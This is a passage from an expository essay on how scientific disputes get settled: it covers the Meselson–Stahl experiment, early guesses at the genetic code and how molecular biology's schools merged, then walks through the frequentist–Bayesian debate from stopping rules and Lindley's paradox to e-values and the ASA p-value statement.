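Meselson and Stahl (1958) opened *The replication of DNA in Escherichia coli* by noting that rival hypotheses about DNA replication predict different destinations for the parent molecule's atoms. They grew *E. coli* B for 14 generations with heavy nitrogen as its only nitrogen source, so that practically all its DNA was heavy. Then they switched the bacteria to ordinary nitrogen and took samples as the bacteria multiplied. They spun the DNA in a caesium chloride solution, which becomes denser towards the outside of a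 centrifuge, and each kind of DNA collected in a band where its density matched the solution's.

| Hypothesis | Bands after one generation | Bands after two generations |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Heavy and light, in equal amounts | One quarter heavy, three quarters light |
| Semiconservative | One band, halfway between | Half halfway, half light |
| Dispersive | One band, halfway between | One band, three quarters of the way to light |

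After one generation, all the DNA was in the halfway band, so the old helix had not stayed intact. This result fit both of the other schemes. After about two generations, however, Meselson and Stahl saw a halfway band and a light band in roughly equal amounts, as the semiconservative hypothesis predicted. Patchwork DNA would have formed a single band that became gradually lighter.

Meselson and Stahl also heated the DNA of intermediate density, and it separated into a heavy part and a light part. They did not assume that each part was a single strand, so a sceptic could still question the molecular details. But the main alternatives had predicted bands that did not appear. Delbrück, whose own scheme had lost, communicated the paper to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

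### Codes worked out on paper

Soon after the double helix was discovered, theorists tried to work out how a sequence of four bases could specify the 20 amino acids in proteins. A pair of bases allows only 16 combinations, which is too few, and a triplet allows 64, which seemed too many. In 1954 the physicist George Gamow proposed that amino acids fitted into diamond-shaped pockets along the DNA, which would come in exactly 20 kinds. The code would overlap, with each base helping to form more than one pocket, so only certain amino acids could sit next to each other. In 1957 Sydney Brenner examined the known protein sequences and found that amino acids had too many different neighbours for any overlapping triplet code to work.

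The same year, Crick, John Griffith and Leslie Orgel suggested a cleverer way to get from 64 triplets to 20 amino acids. A cell that reads a row of letters in threes has to start at the right letter. They proposed that only some triplets had a meaning, and that these were such that starting at the wrong letter would produce only meaningless ones. Such a code needs no punctuation to separate the triplets, so they called it comma-free.

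AAA cannot be a word, because in AAAAAA a reader would find AAA wherever they started. CCC, GGG and UUU (RNA has U where DNA has T) fail for the same reason, which leaves 60 triplets. These fall into 20 sets of three, such as ACG, CGA and GAC, in which each triplet is a rotation of the others. If ACG is a word, then ACGACG contains the other two out of step, so each set can supply at most one word. The maximum is therefore 20, and Crick and co-authors found a list of 20. They admitted that their assumptions were shaky and that they proposed the idea largely because it gave the right number so neatly.

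Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei, biochemists at the US National Institutes of Health, did not belong to this circle. They were trying to make protein in a test tube from the contents of broken *E. coli* cells. In May 1961 they added poly-U, an artificial RNA made entirely of U. By labelling the amino acids, they found that the mixture was making a chain of just one of them, phenylalanine. A run of U's therefore coded for an amino acid, which a comma-free code did not allow. There was no obvious way to repair the theory, because its derivation of the number 20 depended on the ban on repeated letters.

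Nirenberg reported the result to a small audience at a congress in Moscow that August. Crick heard about it and arranged for him to repeat the talk to a much larger one. By 1966 biochemists had worked out the whole code. Of the 64 triplets, 61 specify amino acids, and most amino acids have several triplets, so the match with 20 had been a coincidence.

The poly-U experiment directly identified one word of the genetic code, rather than deciding between a few candidate codes. This helped because there were far too many possible codes to test one by one. Biochemists could then find the other words by similar means, without first choosing a theory.

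### How the schools came to share a subject

Nirenberg and Matthaei had answered a question that mostly geneticists and physicists had been asking. Twenty years earlier, researchers in different fields had much less contact with one another. Crystallographers used X-rays to find the shapes of proteins and DNA, phage workers bred and counted viruses, and biochemists purified cell extracts. According to Stegenga, the microbiologist René Dubos remembered that some of the phage group found ordinary chemistry slow and pedestrian.

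The double helix gave geneticists and crystallographers a common object of study. Watson had trained in phage genetics under Luria before joining a laboratory of crystallographers in Cambridge. The model relied on the X-ray work of Rosalind Franklin and Maurice Wilkins, and it explained Chargaff's finding that DNA contains equal amounts of certain bases. Chargaff had taken up DNA because of Avery's paper. After 1953, geneticists had to learn some chemistry to understand what a mutation was, and crystallographers who studied DNA were also working on heredity.

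People and methods then moved between the groups. According to the National Academy of Sciences, the phage course at Cold Spring Harbor was meant for biochemists and physicists as well as biologists. In 1960 Brenner came from Cambridge and François Jacob from Paris to join Meselson in California for an experiment that would be hard to assign to any one of the old schools. They infected *E. coli* with T4 and used Meselson's heavy atoms and centrifuge to find messenger RNA, the short-lived copy of a gene that carries its sequence to the cell's protein-making machinery.

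Participants wrote much of the early history, and they tended to put their own school near the centre. In 1966 Delbrück's colleagues published a book of memoirs, *Phage and the Origins of Molecular Biology*. John Kendrew, a Cambridge crystallographer, responded that the field had also grown out of structural work, which the book largely left out.

Later recollections of how Avery's discovery was received are not very reliable either. The phage worker Gunther Stent wrote in 1972 that the discovery had been "premature" and had made little impression on geneticists until 1952, but Stegenga reports that it was cited more than 300 times between 1945 and 1954. Delbrück recalled in 1978 that the discovery had come as a total shock. But at a 1946 symposium he organised, the phage workers who mentioned Avery's results were vague about whether the substance Avery had identified was DNA, and one called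 it a nucleoprotein (DNA with protein attached).

Some historians, including Pnina Abir-Am, treat stories like Stent's as founding myths, in which contemporaries fail to recognise the founder. Stegenga accepts part of this but thinks the early doubts were reasonable given the evidence available. Historians disagree about how widespread the doubts were. Cobb writes that scores of researchers soon accepted that genes were DNA, while Stegenga writes that few did. Either way, opinion was mixed for years, so the popular story that the blender experiment suddenly convinced everyone is wrong.

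### What the questions had in common

The fluctuation test and Meselson and Stahl's experiment each had only two or three serious hypotheses to distinguish. These predicted clearly different colony counts in the first case and DNA band positions in the second. Researchers did not have to decide how to weigh simplicity against accuracy, because the losing hypotheses had failed to predict the one result everyone was examining.

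The tests were also quick. *E. coli* divides every 19 minutes in broth, and Luria had his first results within 48 hours. The small cultures held only a fifth of a millilitre, so he could run 20 or even 100 of them. Meselson and Stahl needed an expensive centrifuge, but Caltech already had one, and their bacteria took only an hour or two per generation. Researchers who doubted the plating or the labelling could run a control and have an answer the same week.

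Avery's question lacked one of these advantages. It had only two main candidates and the experiments were fairly quick, but the bacteria would be transformed in the same way whether the cause was DNA or a trace of hidden protein. No single measurement could rule out the last trace, so settling the question took more than a decade and evidence from several fields.

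## Why the dispute over statistical inference could not be settled by data

Luria and Delbrück's argument about resistant bacteria was statistical, but their counts varied so much that people could follow it without a theory of statistics. Statisticians jokingly call this the interocular traumatic test, because the conclusion hits you between the eyes. Many discoveries in particle physics were of this kind, according to *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (Cousins, 2013).

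Most data are less clear-cut. When a fertilised plot yields slightly more wheat than its neighbour, someone has to judge whether the difference is more than luck. By the 1930s statisticians had three main ways of doing this, two frequentist and one Bayesian. The two frequentist camps argued with each other at least as bitterly as they did with the Bayesians.

### What each school wants from an inference

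Suppose someone tosses a coin 12 times, gets nine heads and three tails, and wonders whether the coin is biased towards heads.

Ronald Fisher, a British statistician and geneticist, wanted to measure the evidence against the hypothesis being tested, which statisticians call the null hypothesis. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If the null hypothesis is that a coin is fair, and it lands heads nine times in 12 tosses, the p-value is the probability of nine or more heads, which is 299/4096, or 0.073. A smaller p-value means stronger evidence against the null hypothesis.

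The Polish mathematician Jerzy Neyman and the British statistician Egon Pearson doubted that any such calculation could show whether a particular hypothesis was true. In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), they looked instead for rules that would not lead people wrong too often in the long run. Such a rule has two error rates: how often it rejects a true hypothesis, and how often it accepts a false one. With a fixed amount of data, lowering one usually raises the other. They compared this to a court, which can convict an innocent person or acquit a guilty one, and left it to the investigator to decide which mistake was worse. A common rule limits the first error rate to 5% by rejecting the null hypothesis only when the p-value is below 0.05, and it does not reject the null hypothesis in the coin example.

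For Neyman, "accepting" a hypothesis meant only choosing one action over another, and Neyman (1957) argued that people should speak of inductive behaviour rather than inductive reasoning. Lehmann (1995), in *Neyman's Statistical Philosophy*, points out that Neyman did not always stick to this. A 1961 paper by Neyman and three astronomers and statisticians reported "strong evidence" that some clusters of galaxies were unstable, a finding that did not seem to call for any action.

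Bayesians want a probability for the hypothesis itself. They start with a prior, the probability they give each hypothesis before seeing the data. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed data if that hypothesis is true. Bayesians multiply each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood, then rescale the results to add up to one. This gives the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis after seeing the data.

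Suppose the only alternative to a fair coin is a trick coin that lands heads three times in four. The probability of nine heads in 12 tosses is 0.054 for the fair coin and 0.258 for the trick coin. A person who initially thought the two equally probable should, after seeing this result, give the fair coin a probability of about 0.17.

Lindley (2000), in *The philosophy of statistics*, argues that inference should rest on probability alone, because its rules are the only way to combine uncertainties. Bayesians call beliefs that follow these rules coherent. Someone with incoherent beliefs might accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

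Frequentists ask where the prior comes from. They also object to assigning a probability to a quantity that is fixed but unknown. Neyman's *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher* (1956) illustrates the second objection with two tosses of a fair coin. Before the tosses, the probability of getting exactly one head is one half. If both tosses land heads, substituting the observed number into that statement gives a probability of one half that two equals one. Neyman was criticizing Fisher, who had tried to derive probabilities for unknown quantities without using a prior. Neyman held that if a method produces intervals that contain the true value 95% of the time, the 95% describes the method and not any particular interval.

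### Nine heads and three tails

The p-value of 0.073 is correct only if the experimenter planned to toss the coin 12 times. The experimenter might instead have planned to stop at the third tail, which happened to come on the twelfth toss. The tosses are the same, but the results at least as extreme now consist of every sequence with nine or more heads before the third tail. This happens exactly when the first 11 tosses include at most two tails, as they do in 67 of 2,048 equally probable sequences. The p-value is therefore 0.033, so under the 5% rule the experimenter would now reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair.

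The example comes from Lindley and Phillips (1976), in *Inference for a Bernoulli process (a Bayesian view)*. For a Bayesian, the change of plan makes no difference. Let θ be the coin's probability of landing heads. *The likelihood principle*, an online textbook chapter, gives the likelihood under the first plan as 220 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³, because there are 220 ways to arrange three tails among 12 tosses. Under the second plan the last toss must be a tail, which leaves 55 arrangements, so the likelihood is 55 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³. The first likelihood is four times the second whatever θ is, and that factor cancels when a Bayesian compares hypotheses. The fair coin's posterior probability in the earlier example is therefore 0.17 under either plan.

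Under the likelihood principle, two results with proportional likelihoods provide the same evidence about the unknown quantity. P-values and error rates violate this principle because they depend on results that could have happened but did not.

It seems odd that an experimenter's private plans should affect what the tosses show. The British statistician George Barnard argued that they could not, because nobody else can know what the experimenter intended. The American Bayesian L. J. Savage heard this from Barnard in 1952 and thought it scandalous that anyone in the profession could say something so obviously wrong. Savage told the story in a discussion published in 1962 as *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*. By then he could hardly believe that anyone resisted the idea, and Barnard had partly retracted it.

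Barnard had good reason for his second thoughts. Suppose a researcher trying to prove extrasensory perception decides to continue until the result is significant at the level of one in ten thousand. A reader would surely want to know that. Mayo (2014), in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle*, makes the general point that a researcher who keeps collecting data until the ordinary p-value falls below 0.05 is certain to get there eventually, even if the null hypothesis is exactly true. Peter Armitage, another statistician at the discussion, thought that anyone who didn't know about such a stopping rule would be misled, and asked Savage whether the same rule could also mislead a Bayesian.

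Savage said that an experimenter who keeps collecting data until it favours a hypothesis will probably fail if the hypothesis is false. For example, an experimenter might draw balls from an urn that contains either three red balls and one black or three black and one red, putting each ball back, until the evidence favours the mostly red urn by more than ten to one. Each red ball triples the odds and each black ball divides them by three, so the experimenter needs three more reds than blacks. If the urn is mostly black, the chance of ever reaching that point is 1 in 27. More generally, the chance of ever multiplying someone's odds on a false hypothesis by ten is at most one in ten.

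When the unknown quantity can take many values, however, Savage's limit holds only on average over the prior. He conceded that if the true value is very slightly below zero, a determined experimenter is almost sure to convince a Bayesian that it is above zero. His defence was that this Bayesian had been confident from the start that the value was not so close to zero. This gives some reassurance to people who trust the prior, but it did not answer Armitage's objection.

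### Birnbaum's argument and Mayo's objection

In 1962 the American statistician Allan Birnbaum published an apparent proof that the likelihood principle follows from two ideas most frequentists already accepted.

Under the sufficiency principle, two results of the same experiment provide the same evidence if they agree on everything relevant to the unknown quantity. In 12 planned coin tosses, for example, the order of the heads and tails doesn't matter.

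The conditionality principle grew out of an example by David Cox. A laboratory tosses a coin to choose between a precise instrument and a very poor one, and gets the poor one. Its report should state the accuracy of the poor instrument rather than the average accuracy of the two, because the unused instrument has no bearing on the measurement.

Birnbaum's argument applies these principles to an imaginary experiment. Suppose the experimenter had chosen between the two stopping plans by tossing another coin. The two plans then form one larger experiment, in which nine heads and three tails can occur under either plan. Since the likelihoods are proportional, a report that leaves out the plan loses no information about θ, so by sufficiency the two results are the same evidence. By conditionality, each result is the same evidence as if the experimenter had picked its plan without the extra toss.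 The plan therefore makes no difference to the evidence about θ, and the same reasoning works for any two results with proportional likelihoods.

Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, objects that the two steps conflict. Under conditionality, as Cox meant it, the experimenter assesses the result by the plan actually followed and ignores the larger experiment. But in the sufficiency step, the experimenter assesses the result as part of the larger experiment and discards the record of which plan was followed. The experimenter can do both with the same result only if the two assessments already agree, and then the argument assumes its conclusion.

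Dawid (2014) replies in *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"* that Mayo has attacked a straw man. Birnbaum's own conditionality principle was that a result has the same meaning whether it comes from the larger experiment or from the plan alone, not that one assessment should be preferred. The likelihood principle does follow from Birnbaum's version combined with sufficiency.

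Dawid seems right about the logic, but he agrees that the likelihood principle does not follow from Cox's version of the premise. A frequentist can therefore accept Cox's advice about instruments and reject Birnbaum's stronger premise. Birnbaum came to a similar view. He had rejected the likelihood principle because it gave no way to control how often people would misread their data, and in 1975 he blamed his stronger premise for "the monster of the likelihood axiom". Even a valid proof left each side free to choose which premise to give up, much as Duhem's physicists could choose which assumption to blame for a failed prediction.

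### Lindley's paradox

In 1957 Dennis Lindley described a case in which more data widens a disagreement, though it usually narrows one. He was building on something Harold Jeffreys had noticed in the 1930s.

Suppose a machine fills bags of flour whose weights vary around an average with a standard deviation of one gram. The null hypothesis is that the average is exactly right. An inspector weighs 10,000 bags and finds that they are 0.0196 grams too heavy on average. The standard error, which is the typical error of such an average, is 1/√10,000, or 0.01 grams. The result is 1.96 standard errors from zero (z = 1.96). Its p-value is just under 0.05, so the inspector rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

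A Bayesian inspector might start by giving the null hypothesis a probability of one half. If the machine is off, the inspector expects its error to follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of one gram. Statisticians call this a unit-information prior because it is about as informative as a single observation. If the machine is exactly right, the probability density at the observed average of 0.0196 grams is 5.84 per gram. If it isn't, the average could easily have been anywhere within a gram or two of zero, so the density at 0.0196 is only 0.40 per gram.

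The data therefore favour the null hypothesis by about 14.7 to 1. Cousins gives a general formula for this ratio, which for large samples is (τ√n/σ) × e^(−z²/2), where τ is the spread of the prior, σ the standard deviation of one observation and n the sample size. Here that is 100 × 0.1465. Since the prior odds were even, the posterior probability of the null hypothesis is 14.65/15.65, or about 0.94. With z fixed at 1.96, it rises as the sample grows:

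| Bags weighed | Average error (grams) | p-value | Posterior probability of the null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.196 | 0.05 | about 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.0196 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00196 | 0.05 | 0.99 |

A Bayesian would say that 5% is the wrong threshold for so large a sample. The p-value measures only how surprising the average error would be if the machine were exactly right. An average error of 0.0196 grams is a little surprising in that case, but much more surprising if the machine is off by anything like the amount the inspector expected.

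A frequentist would say that the 0.94 comes largely from the prior. Maurice Bartlett noted in 1957 that the result depends on how widely the prior is spread. If the Bayesian inspector had allowed for errors of around ten grams instead of one, the same data would have given a posterior of 0.993. At the discussion with Savage, Cox argued that such a prior partly prejudges the matter. The data show that any error must lie in a narrow band near zero, and the prior had given that band almost no probability. Cox wanted to know whether the data were consistent with an error of zero, which is a different question. Savage admitted that such priors often misdescribe what people believe, but refused to replace them with a method that no prior could justify.

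Statisticians still disagree about what the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox shows. Wijayatunga (2025), in *Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, attributes it to using an exact null hypothesis to represent a small range of acceptable values. That explanation suits the flour example, because a fiftieth of a gram doesn't matter to customers. It works less well in particle physics, where Cousins points out that researchers often believe the null hypothesis holds far more precisely than they can measure. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) constructs priors for which the sample size no longer matters, but this helps only people willing to adopt them.

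Neyman and Pearson's approach allows some compromise. With 10,000 bags, an inspector could use a much stricter threshold than 5% and still catch any error large enough to matter. This would not remove the disagreement, though. At three standard errors the p-value is 0.003, but the Bayesian inspector would still give the null hypothesis slightly better than even odds.

### Could calibration or prediction decide?

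The two inspectors can find no error in each other's arithmetic and still disagree about what counts as success. Neyman (1977), in *Frequentist probability and frequentist statistics*, described part of the statistician's job as finding rules that ensure the highest "measure" of "success", but data from the flour bags cannot determine which measure to use.

One might reply that seeing who turns out to be right is a neutral standard. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days when they forecast a 70% chance of rain. Statisticians can similarly check their methods on simulated data, where they know the truth.

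In a hypothetical simulation of a huge number of flour factories, half have perfect machines, and the others have errors spread around zero with a standard deviation of one gram. Inspectors weigh 10,000 bags at each. Among the factories whose average error is about 1.96 standard errors from zero, about 94% will have perfect machines, so the Bayesian is well calibrated. Among all the factories with perfect machines, 5% will fail the test, so the frequentist's error rate is also correct. On the same data, both methods do what their supporters promise.

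Now suppose the faulty machines have much smaller errors, with a standard deviation of 0.02 grams. Only about a third of the factories with that result will have perfect machines, so a Bayesian who keeps the old prior and still reports 94% will be badly wrong. The test will still fail 5% of the perfect machines. Frequentists see this as a reason to prefer guarantees that hold whatever the truth is. Bayesians answer that an inspector could never tell from the 5% whether the machine in front of them was faulty, and that a bad prior should be replaced with a better one. Calibration can't decide between them until they agree on which factories to count, which is much the same disagreement. With real factories, there is also no list of which machines were perfect.

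Predictions avoid this last difficulty because everyone can see the next outcome. They fairly test particular models and priors, and a Bayesian with a very bad prior will tend to forecast badly. But they hardly help in the flour example. Individual bags vary by about a gram, so knowing whether the machine is perfect or 0.0196 grams off would reduce the average squared error of a forecast by less than 0.04%. Statisticians who side with Cox against Breiman also would not accept prediction as the main test.

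Data can show that a prior was poor or that a method's real error rate is higher than its inventor claimed, but they can't show whether an inspector should want a low error rate or the probability that a hypothesis is true.

### The quarrel between Fisher and Neyman

Some of the bitterness was personal. As a young man, Fisher had fallen out with Egon Pearson's father, Karl, over how to test a two-by-two table, and Fisher was right. In *A Conversation with Seymour Geisser* (2008), the statistician Geisser suggests that working with a Pearson was probably enough to set Fisher against Neyman. When Karl Pearson retired in 1933, University College London divided his department between Fisher and Egon Pearson, and Neyman soon joined Egon's half, which probably added to the bitterness.

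Yet early relations appear friendlier than Geisser's account suggests. Egon Pearson began the collaboration by writing to Neyman in 1926, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Jerzy Neyman*. When the two submitted their 1933 paper to the Royal Society, Fisher (1932) recommended publication in his referee's report and called the paper "a considerable advance".

*Comments on the Neyman-Fisher Controversy and Its Consequences* (Sabbaghi and Rubin, 2014) recounts how relations between Neyman and Fisher broke down in 1935. Neyman told the Royal Statistical Society that the usual test for the Latin square tended to find differences between treatments that did not exist. Fisher had done much to promote the Latin square, a layout for field experiments in which each treatment appears once in every row and column. He opened the discussion by saying he had hoped that Neyman would speak on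 a subject he knew.

Fisher and Neyman were partly asking different questions. Fisher's null hypothesis was that the treatments had the same effect on every plot, while Neyman's was that they gave the same average yield over the whole field, even if they differed from plot to plot. Fisher allowed that Neyman's question might be more important. Neyman had also made an algebra mistake, and Fisher was the only person in the discussion to identify the faulty equation. Sabbaghi and Rubin, who corrected it, show that Neyman's conclusion about the test does not hold in general.

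Neyman also had a fair complaint about Fisher and Frank Yates's advice on field trials. They had recommended using three or fewer repetitions, and treating two fertilisers as acting independently if a test found no interaction between them. Neyman showed in 1935 that such trials could very often miss real interactions. In 1956 he noted with pleasure that a later book of Fisher's considered six repetitions. Statisticians could settle points like these mathematically without first deciding what inference was for.

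Fisher and Neyman never reconciled. Soon after the 1935 meeting, Fisher tried to make Neyman teach from Fisher's textbook, an episode discussed in Error Statistics' *Fisher and Neyman after anger management?* (2014). Twenty years later, Fisher attacked Neyman's ideas in print, complaining about mathematicians who had no personal contact with the natural sciences. Neyman responded with a similar attack. Egon Pearson's reply, excerpted in Error Statistics' *R.A. Fisher* (2018), was milder. He saw no reason to think there was one best way of connecting mathematical theory with ordinary reasoning. Two other statisticians, George Box and Sigurd Andersen, had compared their position to that of neutral countries in the Cold War.

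Mayo, who writes the Error Statistics blog, thinks the real disagreements between Fisher and Neyman were tiny compared with their animosity. According to Lehmann, both men thought their dispute was fundamentally about whether statistics provides inferences or rules of behaviour. The quarrel probably did some lasting damage. Sabbaghi and Rubin argue that it led statisticians to neglect Neyman's way of describing what each plot would have yielded under each treatment. But it explains little of the dispute between frequentists and Bayesians. Savage, Barnard, Cox and Armitage had no comparable feud, and Savage and Barnard had each been willing to reconsider whether the stopping rule mattered, but the four still could not agree.

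## How statisticians came to share methods without sharing foundations

In 1934 Fisher suggested to Jeffreys, a Bayesian, that they take a few specific puzzles and show the scientific public what results each method gave. They spent three years setting each other awkward problems. Jeffreys then concluded that they would disagree about a particular case only "once in a blue moon", and that both would be a bit doubtful when they did. Van Dongen, van Doorn and colleagues took up Fisher's suggestion with modern statisticians in *Multiple Perspectives on Inference for Two Simple Statistical Scenarios* (2019).

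### Four teams and two datasets

Four teams analysed the same two published datasets, wrote about 300 words on each, and then argued by email. Daniel Lakens and Christian Hennig used frequentist tests. Richard Morey and Saskia Homer relied mainly on frequentist confidence intervals, which are ranges of values that a test would not reject. Quentin Gronau, Johnny van Doorn and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers calculated Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Andrew Gelman, also a Bayesian, worked alone and estimated the size of each effect without testing any hypothesis.

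The first dataset came from a study of cetirizine, an allergy drug, in early pregnancy. Of the 181 women who took it, 14 had babies with birth defects (7.7%), compared with 97 of the 1,685 women who did not (5.8%). The second dataset came from 13 people with post-traumatic stress disorder. Those with more activity in the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear, tended to report more stress.

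| Team | Cetirizine and birth defects | Amygdala and stress |
|---|---|---|
| Lakens and Hennig | p = 0.37 | p = 0.047 |
| Morey and Homer | Odds 37% higher, but possibly up to 124% higher | Correlation anywhere from 0.01 to 0.85 |
| Gronau, van Doorn and Wagenmakers | Bayes factor of 1.8 for a higher risk | Bayes factor of 3.9 for a positive correlation |
| Gelman | 2 percentage points higher, with a standard error of 2 | Slope of 0.6, with a standard error of 0.4 |

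All four teams thought both datasets were inconclusive. On cetirizine, Lakens and Hennig could rule out an increase of ten percentage points but not one of five, and they expected a cost–benefit analysis to show that five was unacceptably high. Gelman thought these data added little because most such drugs probably changed the rate by less than one point. He also wanted to know whether women already at higher risk were more likely to take the drug.

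The second dataset gave a p-value of 0.047, which passes the usual 5% test. Lakens and Hennig still declined to reject the null hypothesis, because the original researchers had looked at several correlations and one could easily have passed by luck. The Bayes factor of 3.9 would raise an even chance of a positive correlation to about 80%, which Gronau's team called modest support.

Although the statisticians agreed on the conclusions, they still argued about methods. Wagenmakers complained that p-values depend on the sampling plan, as Savage had in the discussion published in 1962. He also claimed that frequentists learn from data only through "Bayes by stealth", updating their beliefs informally. Hennig replied that finding a model compatible with the data was already informative. Gelman rejected significance levels and disliked 95% intervals.

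This is only weak evidence that the choice of school rarely matters. The organisers had avoided data with an obvious answer, and teams can easily agree that such data are inconclusive. Hennig wondered whether the teams would have differed more if they had been forced to commit to an answer. Morey pointed out that none of them had a stake in the answers, unlike most people who publish an analysis. Neither dataset was large enough to produce anything like Lindley's paradox.

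### When the answers must agree

Some of the agreement between the schools has a mathematical explanation, which is that their answers can converge as data accumulate. Suppose a frequentist and two Bayesians want to know how often a coin lands heads. The first Bayesian starts by treating every value as equally probable, and the second starts with the beliefs the first would have after seeing ten heads and ten tails. After nine heads in 12 tosses, the frequentist's estimate is 0.75 and the Bayesians' are 0.71 and 0.59. After 9,000 heads in 12,000 tosses, the frequentist's 95% interval runs from 0.742 to 0.758. The first Bayesian's is the same to three decimal places, and the second's runs from 0.742 to 0.757.

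The Bernstein–von Mises theorem makes this general. As data accumulate, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the frequentist's best estimate, with a spread equal to that estimate's standard error. A Bayesian's 95% interval will then contain the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments, which is what Neyman wanted from an interval.

The theorem assumes a correct model with a fixed number of unknowns, and a prior that is smooth and above zero around the true value. A Bayesian whose prior rules out the true value will never find it. If the model is wrong, the interval can be too narrow or too wide, even with unlimited data. If the unknown is a whole curve rather than a few numbers, some reasonable-looking priors lead to the wrong answer. The inspector in the flour example broke the smoothness condition by putting half the prior on a single point, which is why more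 data made that disagreement worse.

A frequentist and a Bayesian can also agree on the size of a clinical trial before they have any data. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson, 2026) describes a frequentist who wants a 5% false-positive rate and a 90% chance of detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, which takes 857 observations. A Bayesian who gives the null and the alternative even odds, considers both mistakes equally bad and wants to be right 92.8% of the time also needs 857. The 92.8% is derived from the frequentist's error rates, so the sample sizes are bound to match for one effect size, but the same figure makes them match for every effect size. The two would still use different thresholds for declaring the trial a success. The Bayesian would accept about a 7% risk of each mistake, while the frequentist would accept a 5% risk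 of a false positive and a 10% risk of missing a real effect.

### Berger's reconciliation

In 2003 the American statistician James Berger asked whether Fisher, Jeffreys and Neyman could have agreed on testing. Suppose one theory predicts an average of −1 and another predicts +1, and an experimenter takes four measurements, each with a standard deviation of one. If the experimenter always picks the theory nearer the observed average, the choice will be wrong 2.3% of the time, whichever theory is true. The standard report would give that same 2.3% whether the observed average was 1, which strongly favours the second theory, or 0.01, which barely favours it.

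Berger proposed calculating the error rate only among experiments with equally strong evidence, as measured by Fisher's p-values. If the average is 0.25, the comparable experiments are those with averages of 0.25 or −0.25. When the first theory is true, −0.25 is about 7.4 times as common as 0.25, so the experimenter picks the wrong theory in about 12% of these cases. A Bayesian who started with even odds would also give the first theory a probability of about 12% after seeing 0.25, so Neyman's error rate and Jeffreys's posterior probability are the same.

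Berger's method would have required each of the three to give something up. Fisher would have had to state an alternative hypothesis, and Neyman to report an error rate that depended on the data. When the alternative covers many possible values, as it did for the flour machine, someone also has to supply a prior for them, so the old objection to priors still applies. The method did not become standard practice.

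### E-values

A newer approach to connecting the rival schools, which statisticians have developed mostly since about 2019, starts from betting. An e-value is a nonnegative number, calculated from the data, with an expected value of at most one if the null hypothesis is true.

For example, a gambler who suspects that a coin favours heads might start with $1 and bet on every toss, so that each head multiplies the money by 1.5 and each tail halves it. If the coin is fair, the average multiplier is one, so the gambler can't expect to gain. After nine heads and three tails, the gambler has 1.5⁹ × 0.5³, or about $4.81, and this is the e-value. With a fair coin, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20, however long the gambler plays. An experimenter who rejects the null hypothesis that the coin is fair only when the e-value reaches 20 therefore has an error rate of at most 5%, and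 can stop at any time. Here the experimenter wouldn't reject it, whether the plan was to toss 12 times or to stop at the third tail.

The same 4.81 is the Bayes factor for the trick coin against the fair one. *Bayes Factor Group Sequential Designs* (2026) notes the close connection between Bayes factors and e-values. It also warns that repeatedly checking the posterior probability of a positive effect can mislead a Bayesian, which was Armitage's worry. E-values avoid this because the limit on the expected value must hold for every possibility the null hypothesis allows. But an experimenter who can fix the sample size in advance usually needs less data with an ordinary test. An e-value also doesn't give the probability of the hypothesis, which some Bayesians want.

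### How simulation spread Bayesian methods

Few scientists took up Bayesian methods because of theorems like these. Lindley wrote in 1986 that every statistician would be a Bayesian after reading the literature thoroughly and honestly, but decades of such arguments had converted only a minority. One obstacle was the amount of arithmetic required. To make the posterior probabilities add up to one, a Bayesian has to sum over every combination of values the unknown quantities could take. In a study of death rates at 20 hospitals, trying just ten values for each rate would take 10²⁰ calculations.

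In 1990 Alan Gelfand and Adrian Smith showed statisticians how to avoid the sum by drawing random samples from the posterior. In one version, Gibbs sampling, the computer starts with a guess for every hospital's rate. It then redraws the first hospital's rate from its distribution given the data and the current guesses for everything else, does the same for each of the other hospitals, and repeats the cycle thousands of times. Eventually each combination of rates appears with a frequency close to its posterior probability. The researcher can then estimate the probability that one hospital is worse than another from the share of draws in which it is.

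*A Bayesian Discrete Framework for Enhancing Decision-Making Processes in Clinical Trial Designs* (2026) dates the surge in Bayesian methods to the early 1990s and cites the computing burden as a major reason for earlier resistance to them. The timing fits this explanation, though cheaper computers also helped frequentist methods. I think the more important difference is what each route required of people.

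Frequentists could use the software to get steadier estimates for small hospitals and still use p-values in other work. They didn't have to accept Lindley's argument, which would have meant concluding that much of their past work was unsound.

### Textbooks and the p-value statement

Most scientists meanwhile kept learning frequentist tests, in a form that neither Fisher nor Neyman would have accepted. From the middle of the century, textbooks combined Fisher's p-value with Neyman and Pearson's fixed threshold, often without mentioning that the two sides had disagreed. A typical student tests a null hypothesis of no difference, states no alternative and rejects the null if p is below 0.05. Without an alternative, the student can't calculate how often the test would miss a real effect. The student may also misread a p-value of 0.001 as a one in a thousand chance of being wrong. Neyman's error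 rate is still the 5% set before the data came in, and the p-value isn't the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

In 2014 the statistician George Cobb complained that colleges taught the 0.05 threshold because scientists used it, and scientists used it because colleges had taught it. His complaint helped prompt the American Statistical Association (ASA) to take its first position on a specific matter of statistical practice. Wasserstein and Lazar, in *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, recall that the experts who drafted it found it fairly easy to identify both points of agreement and points of intense disagreement. The 2016 statement warns that a p-value is not the probability that a hypothesis is true, and that nobody should base a conclusion only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. It expressly avoids foundational controversies, which probably made it possible for the experts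 to finish it.

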